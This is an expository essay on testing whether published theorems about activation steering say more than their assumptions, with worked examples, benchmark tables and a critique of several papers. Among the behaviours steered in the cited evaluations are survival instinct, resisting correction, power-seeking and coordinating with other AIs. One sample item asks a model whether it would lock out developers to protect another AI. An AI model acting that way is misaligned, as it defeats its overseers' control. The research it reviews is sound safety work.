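# Judging theoretical guarantees for activation steering that follow from their own assumptions

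## Steering methods and the guarantees published with them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. It leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't require a new prompt. For example, to make a chatbot flatter its users less, an engineer finds a pattern of activations associated with flattery and subtracts some of it at every word. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods, also called representation engineering. Many papers in the field offer a theorem alongside their experiments, usually that the method is optimal or that it changes one behaviour and leaves the others alone. Some of these theorems follow in a line or two from the assumption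 that concepts are mutually orthogonal directions inside the model, so a reader has to work out how much the theorem adds to the assumption.

### Activations and how to edit them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B, a small open model often used in steering research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of articles on the inner workings of these models, the components of each layer take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their output to it.

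That last step is what makes steering easy. A vector that an experimenter adds goes into the same sum as the vectors that the model's own components add, and all later layers work from the total. The basic edit is

h becomes h + αv

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

The usual recipe for v is the difference of means:

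v = (average of h over examples with the behaviour) − (average of h over examples without it)

The examples often come in pairs. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. One asks the model whether it would lock out a group of developers to protect another company's AI from having its capabilities limited. "Yes" counts as the behaviour and "No" as its absence. The experimenter runs the model on each question with each answer attached, records the activations at a chosen layer, computes the average for each answer, and subtracts one average from the other.

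Other methods use the same data. One takes the first principal component of the paired differences, the direction along which they vary most. Another trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations and uses its weights as the steering vector. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards refusing requests. The average probability of the intended answer was 87.5% with the difference of means, 79.2% with the classifier and 64.5% with the principal component.

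The remaining edits require a little geometry. Let the activation h be the arrow from the origin to (3, 4), and let the concept "formal" be the direction v = (1, 0), which has length one. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so h·v = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. Because v has length one, this number is how far h extends in the direction of v. The projection of h onto v is the arrow (3, 0). Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, as with v and the vertical direction (0, 1). Adding 2v therefore moves the activation to (5, 4) without changing its height. Suppose a second concept, "polite", has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation extends 5 in that direction before the edit and 6.2 after it. The increase of 1.2 is the steering strength, 2, times the dot product of the two concept directions, 0.6. Steering formality therefore also changes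 politeness unless the two directions are orthogonal.

Instead of adding a vector, one can remove a direction altogether. This edit, known as projection or ablation, subtracts the shadow:

h becomes h − (h·v / v·v) v

If v points along the horizontal axis, subtracting a vector's projection onto v takes (3, 4) to (0, 4). Some papers leave out the division by v·v when they compute the projection, which is correct only if v has length one. Subtracting the projection twice gives (−3, 4), a reflection. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) treat this as a way to replace a concept with its opposite.

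A further group of methods learns the edit by optimisation. The simplest keep the form h + αv and search for the v that makes the desired text most probable. Others let the direction depend on the activation. K-Steer, in the compact notation of *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), trains a nonlinear classifier c to recognise behaviours from activations and then applies

h becomes h − α∇L(c(h))

where L is a loss that is low when the classifier detects the wanted behaviours and none of the unwanted ones. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the edit goes the opposite way. There are also affine edits, of the form Wh + b with a matrix W and a vector b. Addition and ablation are both special cases, which is convenient for anyone who wants to prove something about them together.

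### Linear representation and superposition

All this assumes that a concept such as politeness has a direction. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) calls the dominant theoretical framework for concepts in language models. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people have meant at least three things by it.

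In the subspace sense, changing a concept always shifts the vector along the same line, so the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man". In the measurement sense, a linear function of the activation h predicts the concept. For example, if p is the probability that the next word is French, then log(p/(1−p)) = w·h + b for some fixed w and b. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

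Evidence for one sense is not necessarily evidence for another. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection of French text that is disproportionately about men. A classifier trained to detect French could also pick up on maleness, and its weights would mix the two. The classifier might detect French very accurately on such text even though its weights make a poor steering vector. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish the steering vector from the readout direction, the direction along which later layers measure a concept. Suppose later layers measure politeness as r·h, where r is the readout direction. After steering with v, the measurement is r·h + α(r·v), so measured politeness stays the same exactly when v is orthogonal to r. This is a different condition from v being orthogonal to the *steering vector* for politeness, and theorems in this area do not always distinguish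 the two.

None of the three senses requires the directions for different concepts to be orthogonal, but researchers often assume orthogonality along with the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* lists it as one of that hypothesis's assumptions and proposes dropping it, while keeping concepts linear, to explain why steering is unstable.

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and language models seem to use many more features than that. This is a general reason to doubt that feature directions are exactly orthogonal. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap and orthogonality holds at best approximately. The arrangement can work because any one passage involves only a few of the features, which keeps the interference between them small most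 of the time. Wehner and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a much longer vector with few active entries, as an attempt to separate these superimposed concepts.

### What the theorems claim

Steering papers try to prove three kinds of result. One is that the vector, or the edit as a whole, is optimal, but papers differ in what they optimise. Im and Li show that the difference of means minimises the average squared distance between a steered negative example and its positive partner. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive the same vector as the smallest average change that makes the two groups' mean activations equal. Gaintseva and colleagues show that ablation is the smallest affine change that removes all covariance between activation and concept, provided the activations have mean zero, equal variance in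 every direction and no correlations. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses the fact that the shortest path to a plane, here one that separates two classes of activations, is the perpendicular. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how far the steered activation must reach along the concept's direction and minimises a weighted distance from the original. All five objectives are defined on activations, and none measures the text the model goes on to write.

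Another claim is that steering one behaviour leaves others unchanged. Ogasawara and colleagues change coordinates to give each steering vector its own axis, so steering one trait alters exactly one coordinate. Park and colleagues prove that adding the right vector makes the target concept more likely without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it.

The remaining claim is that steering moves outputs as intended. According to a theorem in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), as the steering strength α grows, the next-token probabilities of most tokens in the target concept rise to a peak and then fall. This is less reassuring than a steady rise but more informative. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that control robots, where the output is a physical quantity such as sideways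 movement. The theory predicts that this quantity rises with the steering strength.

Of the three claims, the one about outputs is closest to what users of steering care about. It is also the hardest to prove, because the proof has to account for everything between the edited layer and the final probabilities or exclude it by assumption.

Researchers want theoretical guarantees because steering has a reputation for being ad hoc. Gaintseva and colleagues complain that existing methods rely largely on "heuristic vector manipulations" with unintended side effects and no solid guarantees. Singh and colleagues remark that translation by the difference of means had been in use without a theoretical justification. In practice, according to Im and Li, someone who wants to steer a model has several methods to choose from and little basis for choosing.

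Experiments have not settled whether steering works better than prompting. Wehner and colleagues found that steering beat prompting in about three quarters of published comparisons, but warned that most of these came from papers on steering methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) then tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models under matched conditions. No activation steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline did without also causing more side effects. A proof could cover prompts and concepts that nobody has tried, which a benchmark cannot do, but only where the proof's assumptions are true of the model.

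### Trivial guarantees

A trivial guarantee is a result that restates its assumptions or definitions, or that holds regardless of what the model has learned. Such a result can be correct, but it gives someone who doubted the method no reason to doubt it less. Trivial guarantees arise in three ways, each with a different remedy.

*The conclusion restates an assumption.* A reviewer might well meet a proposition like this one. Let v₁, …, vₖ be orthogonal unit vectors, one for each concept, and suppose that a model with activation h expresses concept j to the degree h·vⱼ. Then adding αv₁ to h raises concept 1 by α and leaves every other concept unchanged, because (h + αv₁)·vⱼ = h·vⱼ + α(v₁·vⱼ), and v₁·vⱼ is zero for every other concept. This result follows directly from two assumptions, that the vectors are orthogonal and that the dot products measure what the model expresses. The proposition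 does no harm if the paper also tests both assumptions on a real model. Without those tests, it is not evidence that steering has no off-target effects.

Some guarantees hold by construction of the method, with almost no assumptions about the model, so they cannot fail. The one-coordinate result of Ogasawara and colleagues is an example. Their change of coordinates works for any set of linearly independent vectors, so it would work just as well for vectors computed from randomly split examples, which is how Yang and colleagues build their random control. The guarantee covers only the new coordinates. Whether later layers respond to those coordinates separately is an empirical question, and Ogasawara and colleagues report that their method reduces interference between traits but does not eliminate it.

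*Almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal.* The cosine similarity of two random vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length one) has a typical size of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. Ogasawara and colleagues computed steering vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness in that model and found a cosine similarity of 0.028. This is fairly close to what chance would give, so on its own it is weak evidence that the model represents the two traits separately. They also found a similarity of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, which chance would practically never produce.

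*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with a random vector almost surely yields an activation that no prompt could have produced, and then extends the result to difference-of-means vectors. Because this is a claim about steering in general, it is stronger for holding almost everywhere. Such generality is a fault only when an author offers the result as evidence about one particular vector.

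How much a guarantee tells us does not depend on the length of its proof. Park and colleagues give a short argument with real content. In their setting, the model computes next-token probabilities from dot products λ·γ, where λ is the final vector for the context and γ is a vector for a candidate word. If every γ is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products stay the same, and so do the probabilities. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for the old and new vectors. Yet the change can turn a right angle between two word directions into almost any other angle. This one-line argument assumes nothing about which concepts the model has learned. It raises a problem for much of steering theory, because "these two concepts are orthogonal" has no definite meaning in that space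 without a specified inner product (a rule for measuring angles) and a reason for choosing it. By contrast, a derivation that takes pages of matrix algebra to get from orthogonal readout directions to zero interference may establish no more than the two-line proposition about v₁, …, vₖ.

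## Checking a claim that a steering vector is optimal

Every valid theorem follows from its assumptions, so that alone is no objection to a theorem about steering. Trouble starts when the assumptions are at least as hard to check as the conclusion, or so weak that the conclusion would hold for any data whatsoever. A reader can look for both faults with pen and paper:

1. Write each assumption as an equation, including any that the paper gives only in words.
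2. Write the conclusion as an equation and substitute the assumptions into it. For a claim of optimality, this means naming the quantity that the vector minimises and the set of vectors it competes with.
3. Mark each step that needs more than algebra and definitions, such as a symmetry of the data or a fact about how later layers respond.
4. Replace the concept with a nonsense one and go through the proof again. A coin toss will do: for each pair of activations, let it decide which one counts as showing the behaviour. If every line of the proof still holds, the theorem is no evidence that the model represents the original concept or that steering will change it.

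### The difference of means as a least-squares vector

Im and Li's Theorem 3.1 is a good first case because it is short and likely to be cited. It concerns pairs of activations, h₊ from a response with the behaviour and h₋ from one without it, with difference D = h₊ − h₋. E denotes the average over pairs, and ‖x‖² is the squared length of x. The theorem assumes only that h₊ and h₋ have finite averages. In this notation, it states that E‖D − v‖², the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊, is smallest when v is the difference of means E[D].

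To see why, split the error into two parts:

D − v = (D − E[D]) + (E[D] − v)

Squaring the length and averaging produces a cross term, which vanishes because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. What remains is

E‖D − v‖² = ‖E[D] − v‖² + tr Cov(D)

where tr Cov(D) is the variance of the differences, added up over all coordinates. The vector v appears only in the squared length ‖E[D] − v‖², which is zero exactly when v = E[D]. Im and Li reach the same point by setting the gradient of the objective to zero and noting that the objective is convex.

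Step 3 leaves no marks on this proof. The average minimises squared error for any list of numbers, including rainfall figures, and nothing in the derivation concerns language models. (Strictly, the theorem needs finite variance as well. Otherwise the squared distance is infinite for every v and there is nothing to minimise.)

If the pairs are labelled by coin toss, each D keeps its length but has a random sign, so E[D] and the optimal vector are both zero. In a dataset of N pairs, the average won't be exactly zero. Its expected squared length is E‖D‖²/N, and by the theorem this noise is the optimal steering vector for the coin toss on that dataset. The theorem also holds for an untrained network. Shuffling the partners doesn't change the optimal vector, because E[h₊ − h₋] equals E[h₊] − E[h₋] however the activations are paired. Im and Li explicitly state the theorem for "any joint distribution"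 of pairs.

An optimal steering vector can still work poorly. Suppose there are two pairs, with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). The optimal vector is their average, (1, 0). It leaves errors of (0, 3) and (0, −3), each with a squared length of 9. Without steering, the errors are the differences themselves, each with a squared length of 10, so the optimal vector removes only a tenth of the squared distance.

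That fraction, ‖E[D]‖² / E‖D‖², would be worth reporting. It equals 1 in the idealised case Im and Li use to introduce their theorem, where every positive activation is its negative partner plus the same fixed vector. For labels assigned by coin toss, it is about 1/N. Im and Li report neither the fraction nor the squared distance for any of the vectors they compare.

In the same two pairs, the differences vary only vertically, so their first principal component is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the average. Adding it leaves errors of (1, 2) and (1, −4), with an average squared length of 11, which is worse than not steering. Im and Li found that in real activations for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the direction of greatest variation was nearly orthogonal to the direction that distinguished the positive examples from the negative ones.

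### Squared distance and the answers a model gives

Im and Li compared four vectors: the difference of means, the weights of a linear classifier, the first principal component of the differences, and the first principal component of the activations. They added each vector at layer 13 and measured the average probability of the intended answer to multiple-choice questions. Averaged over seven behaviours, this probability was 71% for the difference of means, 56% for the classifier and 53% for each principal component. The difference of means scored highest on all seven behaviours, by 6 to 25 percentage points. It also performed best on all seven when they subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviour.

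They then asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of ten. The open-ended columns below give the difference in rating between adding a vector and subtracting it.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, difference of means | Multiple choice, classifier | Open-ended, difference of means | Open-ended, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9% | 41.7% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
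| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 79.5% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (an answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory) | 65.1% | 54.0% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 40.3% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

Im and Li write that the multiple-choice results match their theorem well. But the theorem is about squared distance and the experiments measure answers, so neither the multiple-choice nor the open-ended results are evidence for or against it. The theorem applies to all data, so if the multiple-choice results confirmed it, the open-ended results would count against it. On the open-ended data, the classifier did better on three of the seven behaviours, and its effect on corrigibility was more than three times as large. Both sets of results are still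 useful evidence about which vector to try first, particularly for multiple-choice questions.

Squared distance and answer probability can come apart very easily. In the simplest model of the later layers, the log-odds of the intended answer are r·h plus a constant, where r is the readout direction. Adding c times the difference of means raises the log-odds by c(r·E[D]). If r·E[D] is positive, the probability keeps rising as c grows. The squared distance is

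(c − 1)²‖E[D]‖² + tr Cov(D)

which is lowest at c = 1, returns to its unsteered value at c = 2, and is worse than that from there on. For the two pairs above it is 9, 10 and 13 at c = 1, 2 and 3. Im and Li chose the multiplier for each method by trying values from 0.5 to 3 on a validation set. So they were prepared to use multipliers at which, judged by the quantity in their theorem, steering is worse than leaving the model alone. That was a sensible way to run the experiment, but it means that the theorem wasn't guiding it.

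The cap of 3 on the multiplier also matters because the two methods' vectors can differ in length. Im and Li show that the first step of training a classifier from zero goes in exactly the direction of the difference of means. On the corrigibility data, the finished classifier still pointed in a similar direction, but its vector was much shorter, and they attribute its weaker effect to this. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore reflect length, which a wider range of multipliers would have evened out.

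The squared distance also leaves out how steering affects examples that are already positive, since it concerns only moving negative examples towards positive ones. On questions that the unsteered model already answered as intended, steering with the difference of means lowered the probability of the intended answer for all seven behaviours, by 53 percentage points for survival instinct. The classifier's vector raised that probability for all seven.

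For comparison, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves a result directly about outputs, which is that token probabilities rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. Let M(z) be the rate at which steering raises the model's score for token z, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The token's probability rises as long as M(z) exceeds the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with the steering strength at a rate equal to the variance of M, because probability keeps moving towards the tokens with the highest M. Eventually the average exceeds M(z) for every token except those with the highest M, and each token's probability falls once the average has passed its M(z). A reader applying step 3 would mark the variance argument. The theorem also holds for a random vector, but this isn't a flaw, because the claim is about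 steering strength in general.

### What a larger benchmark found

If "optimal" meant "steers best", no other fixed vector should beat the difference of means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. A language model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores zero. Wu and colleagues scaled nearly all the vectors to length one, then picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Differences in the vectors' original lengths should therefore matter less than they did for Im and Li.

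They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a random passage containing the concept above a random passage without it.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
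| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector, trained to make example responses probable | 0.026 | 0.912 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, is the important row. Its training is more elaborate than computing a difference of means, but in use it also adds a fixed vector to the activations. Theorem 3.1 covers every such vector, of any length, so ReFT-r1's vector cannot have a smaller squared distance than the difference of means. ReFT-r1 still scored more than twice as high.

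Training on outputs doesn't guarantee better steering either. The supervised steering vector came last, even though it was trained on the text the model produces, which seems closer to what a user wants. Part of its low score may come from the set-up, because it wasn't scaled to unit length like the others. Wu and colleagues found it hard to steer with at that length. Detecting concepts well is also no guarantee of good steering. The classifier detected them as well as the difference of means did, with no statistically significant gap, but had less than half the steering score.

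### An optimality proof that depends on symmetry

*Genesis Steering* (October 2026) has a more interesting proposition. The method computes a difference-of-means vector from the model's fine-tuning examples, with refusals as the positive class and compliant answers as the negative class. According to Proposition 1, which needs two assumptions, this vector gives the shortest route across the boundary between the classes.

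Activations are *elliptical* when their density at a point h depends only on (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where μ is the overall average and Σ is a matrix that sets the shape of the distribution. Points of equal density form ellipses around μ, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. When the variances are finite, Σ is proportional to the covariance matrix.

*A boundary across a principal axis.* An example is a refusal exactly when u·(h − μ) exceeds some threshold τ, where u is a unit eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σ only stretches it (Σu = λu). The eigenvectors of Σ point along the axes of the ellipses.

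The conclusion is μ₊ − μ₋ = βu with β positive, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages.

The proof uses reflections. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud is centred on the origin, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The boundary is the vertical line through the centre, and everything to its right is a refusal. The point (1, 2) has a mirror image at (1, −2). The cloud is equally dense at both points because it is symmetric about the horizontal axis, and both are refusals because they lie on the same side of the boundary. Every refusal has a mirror image of this kind, so the vertical parts cancel and the average refusal lies on the horizontal axis. The same is true of the average compliant example. The two averages are on opposite sides of the boundary, so the line between them runs along u. In higher dimensions, the components along every axis except u cancel in the same way.

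The rest of the proof uses only the fact that the shortest path from a point to a plane is the perpendicular. From a point at perpendicular distance g, the path in a unit direction q has length g/|u·q|, where u is the plane's unit normal.

This proof gets a mark at step 3, for the reflection, and it also does better than Theorem 3.1 at step 4. If a coin toss decides which examples are labelled refusals, both classes appear on both sides of every boundary, so the second assumption is false and the proposition no longer applies. The proposition therefore restricts the labels, but it doesn't restrict where the data came from. It applies to any elliptical cloud with a boundary across one of its axes, even if the data are recipes, so it gives no reason to prefer a model's own fine-tuning examples. The boundary also separates labelled examples, and need not be where the model itself switches from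 complying to refusing.

Substitution turns up a more serious problem. Keep the elliptical data, but let the boundary be w·(h − μ) = τ for any unit vector w, which need not be an eigenvector. Now whiten the data, using the coordinates z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), in which the cloud is perfectly round. The condition for a refusal becomes

(Σ^(1/2)w)·z > τ

In a round cloud every direction is an axis, so the reflection argument works for any boundary. It makes the difference between the class averages of z a positive multiple of Σ^(1/2)w. Going back to the original coordinates multiplies this by Σ^(1/2) again:

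μ₊ − μ₋ = βΣw

The difference of means is therefore parallel to Σw for any linear boundary. It is parallel to w, and so perpendicular to the boundary, exactly when Σw = λw, which is the eigenvector assumption. For elliptical data and a linear boundary, the assumption that w is an eigenvector of Σ is therefore equivalent to the conclusion that the difference of means is perpendicular to the boundary.

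Suppose the boundary in the two-dimensional example is tilted so that w = (1, 1)/√2, with Σ still diag(4, 1). The points (1, 2) and (1, −2) still have equal density, but now only (1, 2) is a refusal, so the cancellation fails. The difference of means points along Σw, in the direction (4, 1). The cosine of its angle with w is 5/√34, or about 0.857, so the two directions are about 31 degrees apart. Crossing the boundary along the difference of means requires moving about 17% farther than the shortest route.

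The result is most fragile when u is an axis along which the cloud has little variance, though *Genesis Steering* calls the eigenvector assumption mild because u can be any axis of the cloud, including a low-variance one. For example, if the variances are 100 and 1 and w is 6 degrees off the narrow axis, the difference of means is 79 degrees away from w, and the route along that difference is about five times as long as the shortest one.

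The paper tests neither assumption directly. For the elliptical shape, it cites other work that fits Gaussian models to activations to flag unusual inputs. A test would have been feasible, since the paper does check an assumption behind its other proposition. It reports that this assumption, that a certain way of selecting examples leaves the class averages unchanged, does not hold.

*Genesis Steering* also reports d′, which bears indirectly on the elliptical shape. As *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) explains, d′ measures how well the two classes separate along the line of the difference of means. It is usually defined as the gap between the class averages divided by the spread within each class. If a Gaussian cloud had a boundary through its centre, each class would be half of a bell curve and d′ would be 2.65. *Genesis Steering* reports average values of 3.29 and 2.75 for its two models.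 The higher value looks more like two partly separate clumps than one cloud cut in half, but this is weak evidence, because computing d′ on the same examples that define the line inflates it. Even with two clumps, the proposition would still need the eigenvector condition. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance W, and w is the normal of the best linear boundary, then the difference of means is parallel to Ww, so it is parallel to w only if it is an eigenvector of W.

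Testing the conclusion directly would be easier than testing the eigenvector assumption. The first test requires only the classifier's normal w and its cosine with the difference of means, while the second requires w and Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions. Both tests require many more examples than dimensions, because with fewer examples many different boundaries separate the classes perfectly and w is not well defined.

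Even where both assumptions hold, the shortest route depends on the distance measure. *Genesis Steering* uses Euclidean distance. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* weights the squared distance by a matrix Σ, so that moving in a high-variance direction increases the distance more. It also keeps the activation at a fixed length. Without that condition, the shortest route to the boundary under this weighting is along Σ⁻¹w. In the tilted example this is the direction (1, 4), while the shortest Euclidean route is (1, 1) and the difference of means is (4, 1). The fixed length makes the problem harder because a search could settle on a local optimum, and the paper proves in its main theorem that its procedure reaches the global optimum. This is a substantial result about the search, and it holds for any concept direction the user supplies, including a random one.

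## Checking a claim that other behaviours are left untouched

The same four steps work on claims that steering one behaviour leaves the others alone. Many of these claims come down to one decomposition. Write the activation as

h = au + bw + e

where u is the steering vector, w is the direction of another concept, e is everything else, and u, w and e are orthogonal to one another. Adding αu gives

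h + αu = (a + α)u + bw + e

Neither b nor e has changed. The algebra holds for any orthogonal u and w, including two random ones, so it doesn't depend on which concepts they represent, if any. It shows only that moving along one coordinate leaves the others unchanged. This becomes a claim about behaviour only if later layers use b as their measure of the other concept.

### Steering vectors and readout directions

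Let u = (1, 0) be the steering vector for formality and w = (0, 1) the one for politeness, and let the activation be (2, 1), so its coordinate along w is b = 1. Suppose later layers measure politeness along the readout direction r = (0.5, 1). Measured politeness is 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2. Adding 2u moves the activation to (4, 1). This leaves b at 1 but raises measured politeness to 3, even though the two steering vectors are orthogonal.

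Steering vectors can also overlap without causing an off-target effect. If the steering vector for politeness is (0.6, 0.8) and its readout direction is (0, 1), adding u doesn't change measured politeness, even though the two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Orthogonal steering vectors are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding off-target effects, which depend on whether u is orthogonal to the readout directions.

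Finding a steering vector that works is not enough to identify r, because half of all directions have a positive dot product with r, and any vector in one of those directions raises measured politeness.

Ogasawara and colleagues provide a real example with their vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, the nearly orthogonal pair mentioned earlier. They measured wealth-seeking by the gap between the model's raw scores for the wealth-seeking answer and the alternative. As they varied the strength of the short-sightedness vector from −2 to 2, the wealth-seeking score had a standard deviation of 0.57. For comparison, steering wealth-seeking itself from −1 to 1 changed the score by 1.9 when they also subtracted the short-sightedness vector, and by 1.2 when they added it. Overlapping directions can't explain this difference, because if the later layers were linear, adding a second vector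 would shift the score by a constant without changing the effect of steering wealth-seeking.

### Giving each trait its own coordinate

When steering vectors overlap, Ogasawara and colleagues change coordinates so that each vector gets its own axis. Take two traits with steering vectors u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and an activation x = (1, 1, 1). The method writes x as a combination of the steering vectors plus a remainder orthogonal to both:

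x = −0.333u₁ + 1.667u₂ + (0, 0, 1)

The new coordinates are −0.333 for trait 1 and 1.667 for trait 2. Adding u₁ changes the activation to (2, 1, 1) and the coordinates to 0.667 and 1.667. Trait 2's coordinate stays the same, as the theorem guarantees, but the dot product of the activation with u₂ rises from 1.4 to 2.2. The increase of 0.8 equals u₁·u₂, the interference that the method is meant to remove. If later layers use the dot product with u₂ to detect trait 2, the change of coordinates has made no difference.

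Trait 2's coordinate is the dot product of the activation with (0, 1.667, 0). The guarantee therefore applies to behaviour only if later layers measure trait 2 along that direction, which is 53 degrees from u₂. The corresponding angle is about 60 degrees for power-seeking and coordination with other AIs, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

There is also a general reason to doubt that these coordinates are properties of the model. Each one depends on which other traits the experimenter has included. Adding a third steering vector that overlaps with u₂ changes the direction that defines trait 2's coordinate, even though the model stays the same. Ogasawara and colleagues object to an earlier way of scaling steering vectors because including one trait affects how another is steered, but their own method of setting a trait's coordinate has the same drawback.

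The paper's appendix allows several ways of changing a coordinate, including adding to it. If we add α to coordinate j and convert back, the activation changes by αu_j, because the coordinates multiply the steering vectors, and this is ordinary steering. The method also rescales the axes, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

This makes one of their results puzzling. They tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic at the same time, and compared ordinary addition with an "orthogonal" additive variant. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the answer showing each trait.

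| Edit | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Subtract sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Add warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, orthogonal addition | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting the coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

If orthogonal addition is the additive update in the appendix, with the same step sizes, it is the same edit as ordinary addition and should give the same 30.0%. The paper doesn't define the variant separately. The steps may have differed in size, or the vectors may have. Elsewhere the appendix describes orthogonalisation as removing the projection of one vector onto the other, which really is a different edit. In the example, it replaces u₁ with

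u₁ − 0.8u₂ = (0.36, −0.48, 0)

Adding this vector keeps the dot product with u₂ at 1.4 but lowers trait 2's coordinate from 1.667 to 0.867, so the theorem about coordinates doesn't cover this edit. A reviewer should check which edit the code performs.

Either way, the decoupling is partial. If the two edits hadn't interfered, warmth should have ended up near 66.0%, the level produced by adding the warmth vector alone. Setting the coordinates recovers 13 of the 36 percentage points that ordinary addition loses, and leaves the model less warm than it was without steering. Subtracting sycophancy lowers warmth by 35 points, while adding warmth barely affects sycophancy. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry by itself. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that sycophancy was already close to its ceiling. They also note that even after the change of coordinates,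 hardly any of their training examples were in the region they were steering towards, warm but not sycophantic.

The theorem is more useful for edits that *set* a trait to a chosen level. The simpler version of this method moves the activation along u₁ until its dot product with u₁ reaches a target, then does the same for u₂. If the targets are 2 and 0, the first move takes x to (2, 1, 1) and the second takes it to (0.24, −0.32, 1). The dot product with u₁ started at 1 and reached its target of 2, but setting trait 2 then lowered it to 0.24. Setting coordinates avoids this, and the theorem proves that the order of the edits makes no difference, as was already true of plain addition. This property is useful, even though it is pure algebra.

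They also measured how far one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other. The average standard deviation over the strongly correlated pairs was:

| Edit | Measured trait steered first | Measured trait steered second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Setting dot products | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Setting coordinates | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last row is a little over half the value for ordinary addition. This is a worthwhile reduction, but the row would be zero if later layers measured each trait by its coordinate alone. Setting dot products does even better, averaging about 0.67 over the two orders, so most of the benefit seems to come from setting a level instead of adding a vector. The new coordinates make the two traits equally sensitive, whichever comes first.

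### An edit that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, take a different approach to the problem. They want a model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, without refusing harmless requests. Adding a refusal vector to every activation blocks jailbreaks but ruins the model for everyone else. Their edit depends on the activation:

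h becomes h + αΔh

where Δ is a matrix. They want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones.

To get the zero, they collect activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H and look for directions orthogonal to all of them. These directions make up the *null space*. Suppose q is an eigenvector of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero. Then

0 = qᵀHHᵀq = ‖Hᵀq‖²

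The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products of q with every sampled activation, so each dot product must be zero. Let P be the projection onto the space of all such q. Then Ph = 0 for any harmless activation h in the sample, and setting Δ = MP gives Δh = MPh = 0 for every matrix M and every strength α. M is therefore free, and it is fitted by regularised least squares to map malicious activations to the refusal vector.

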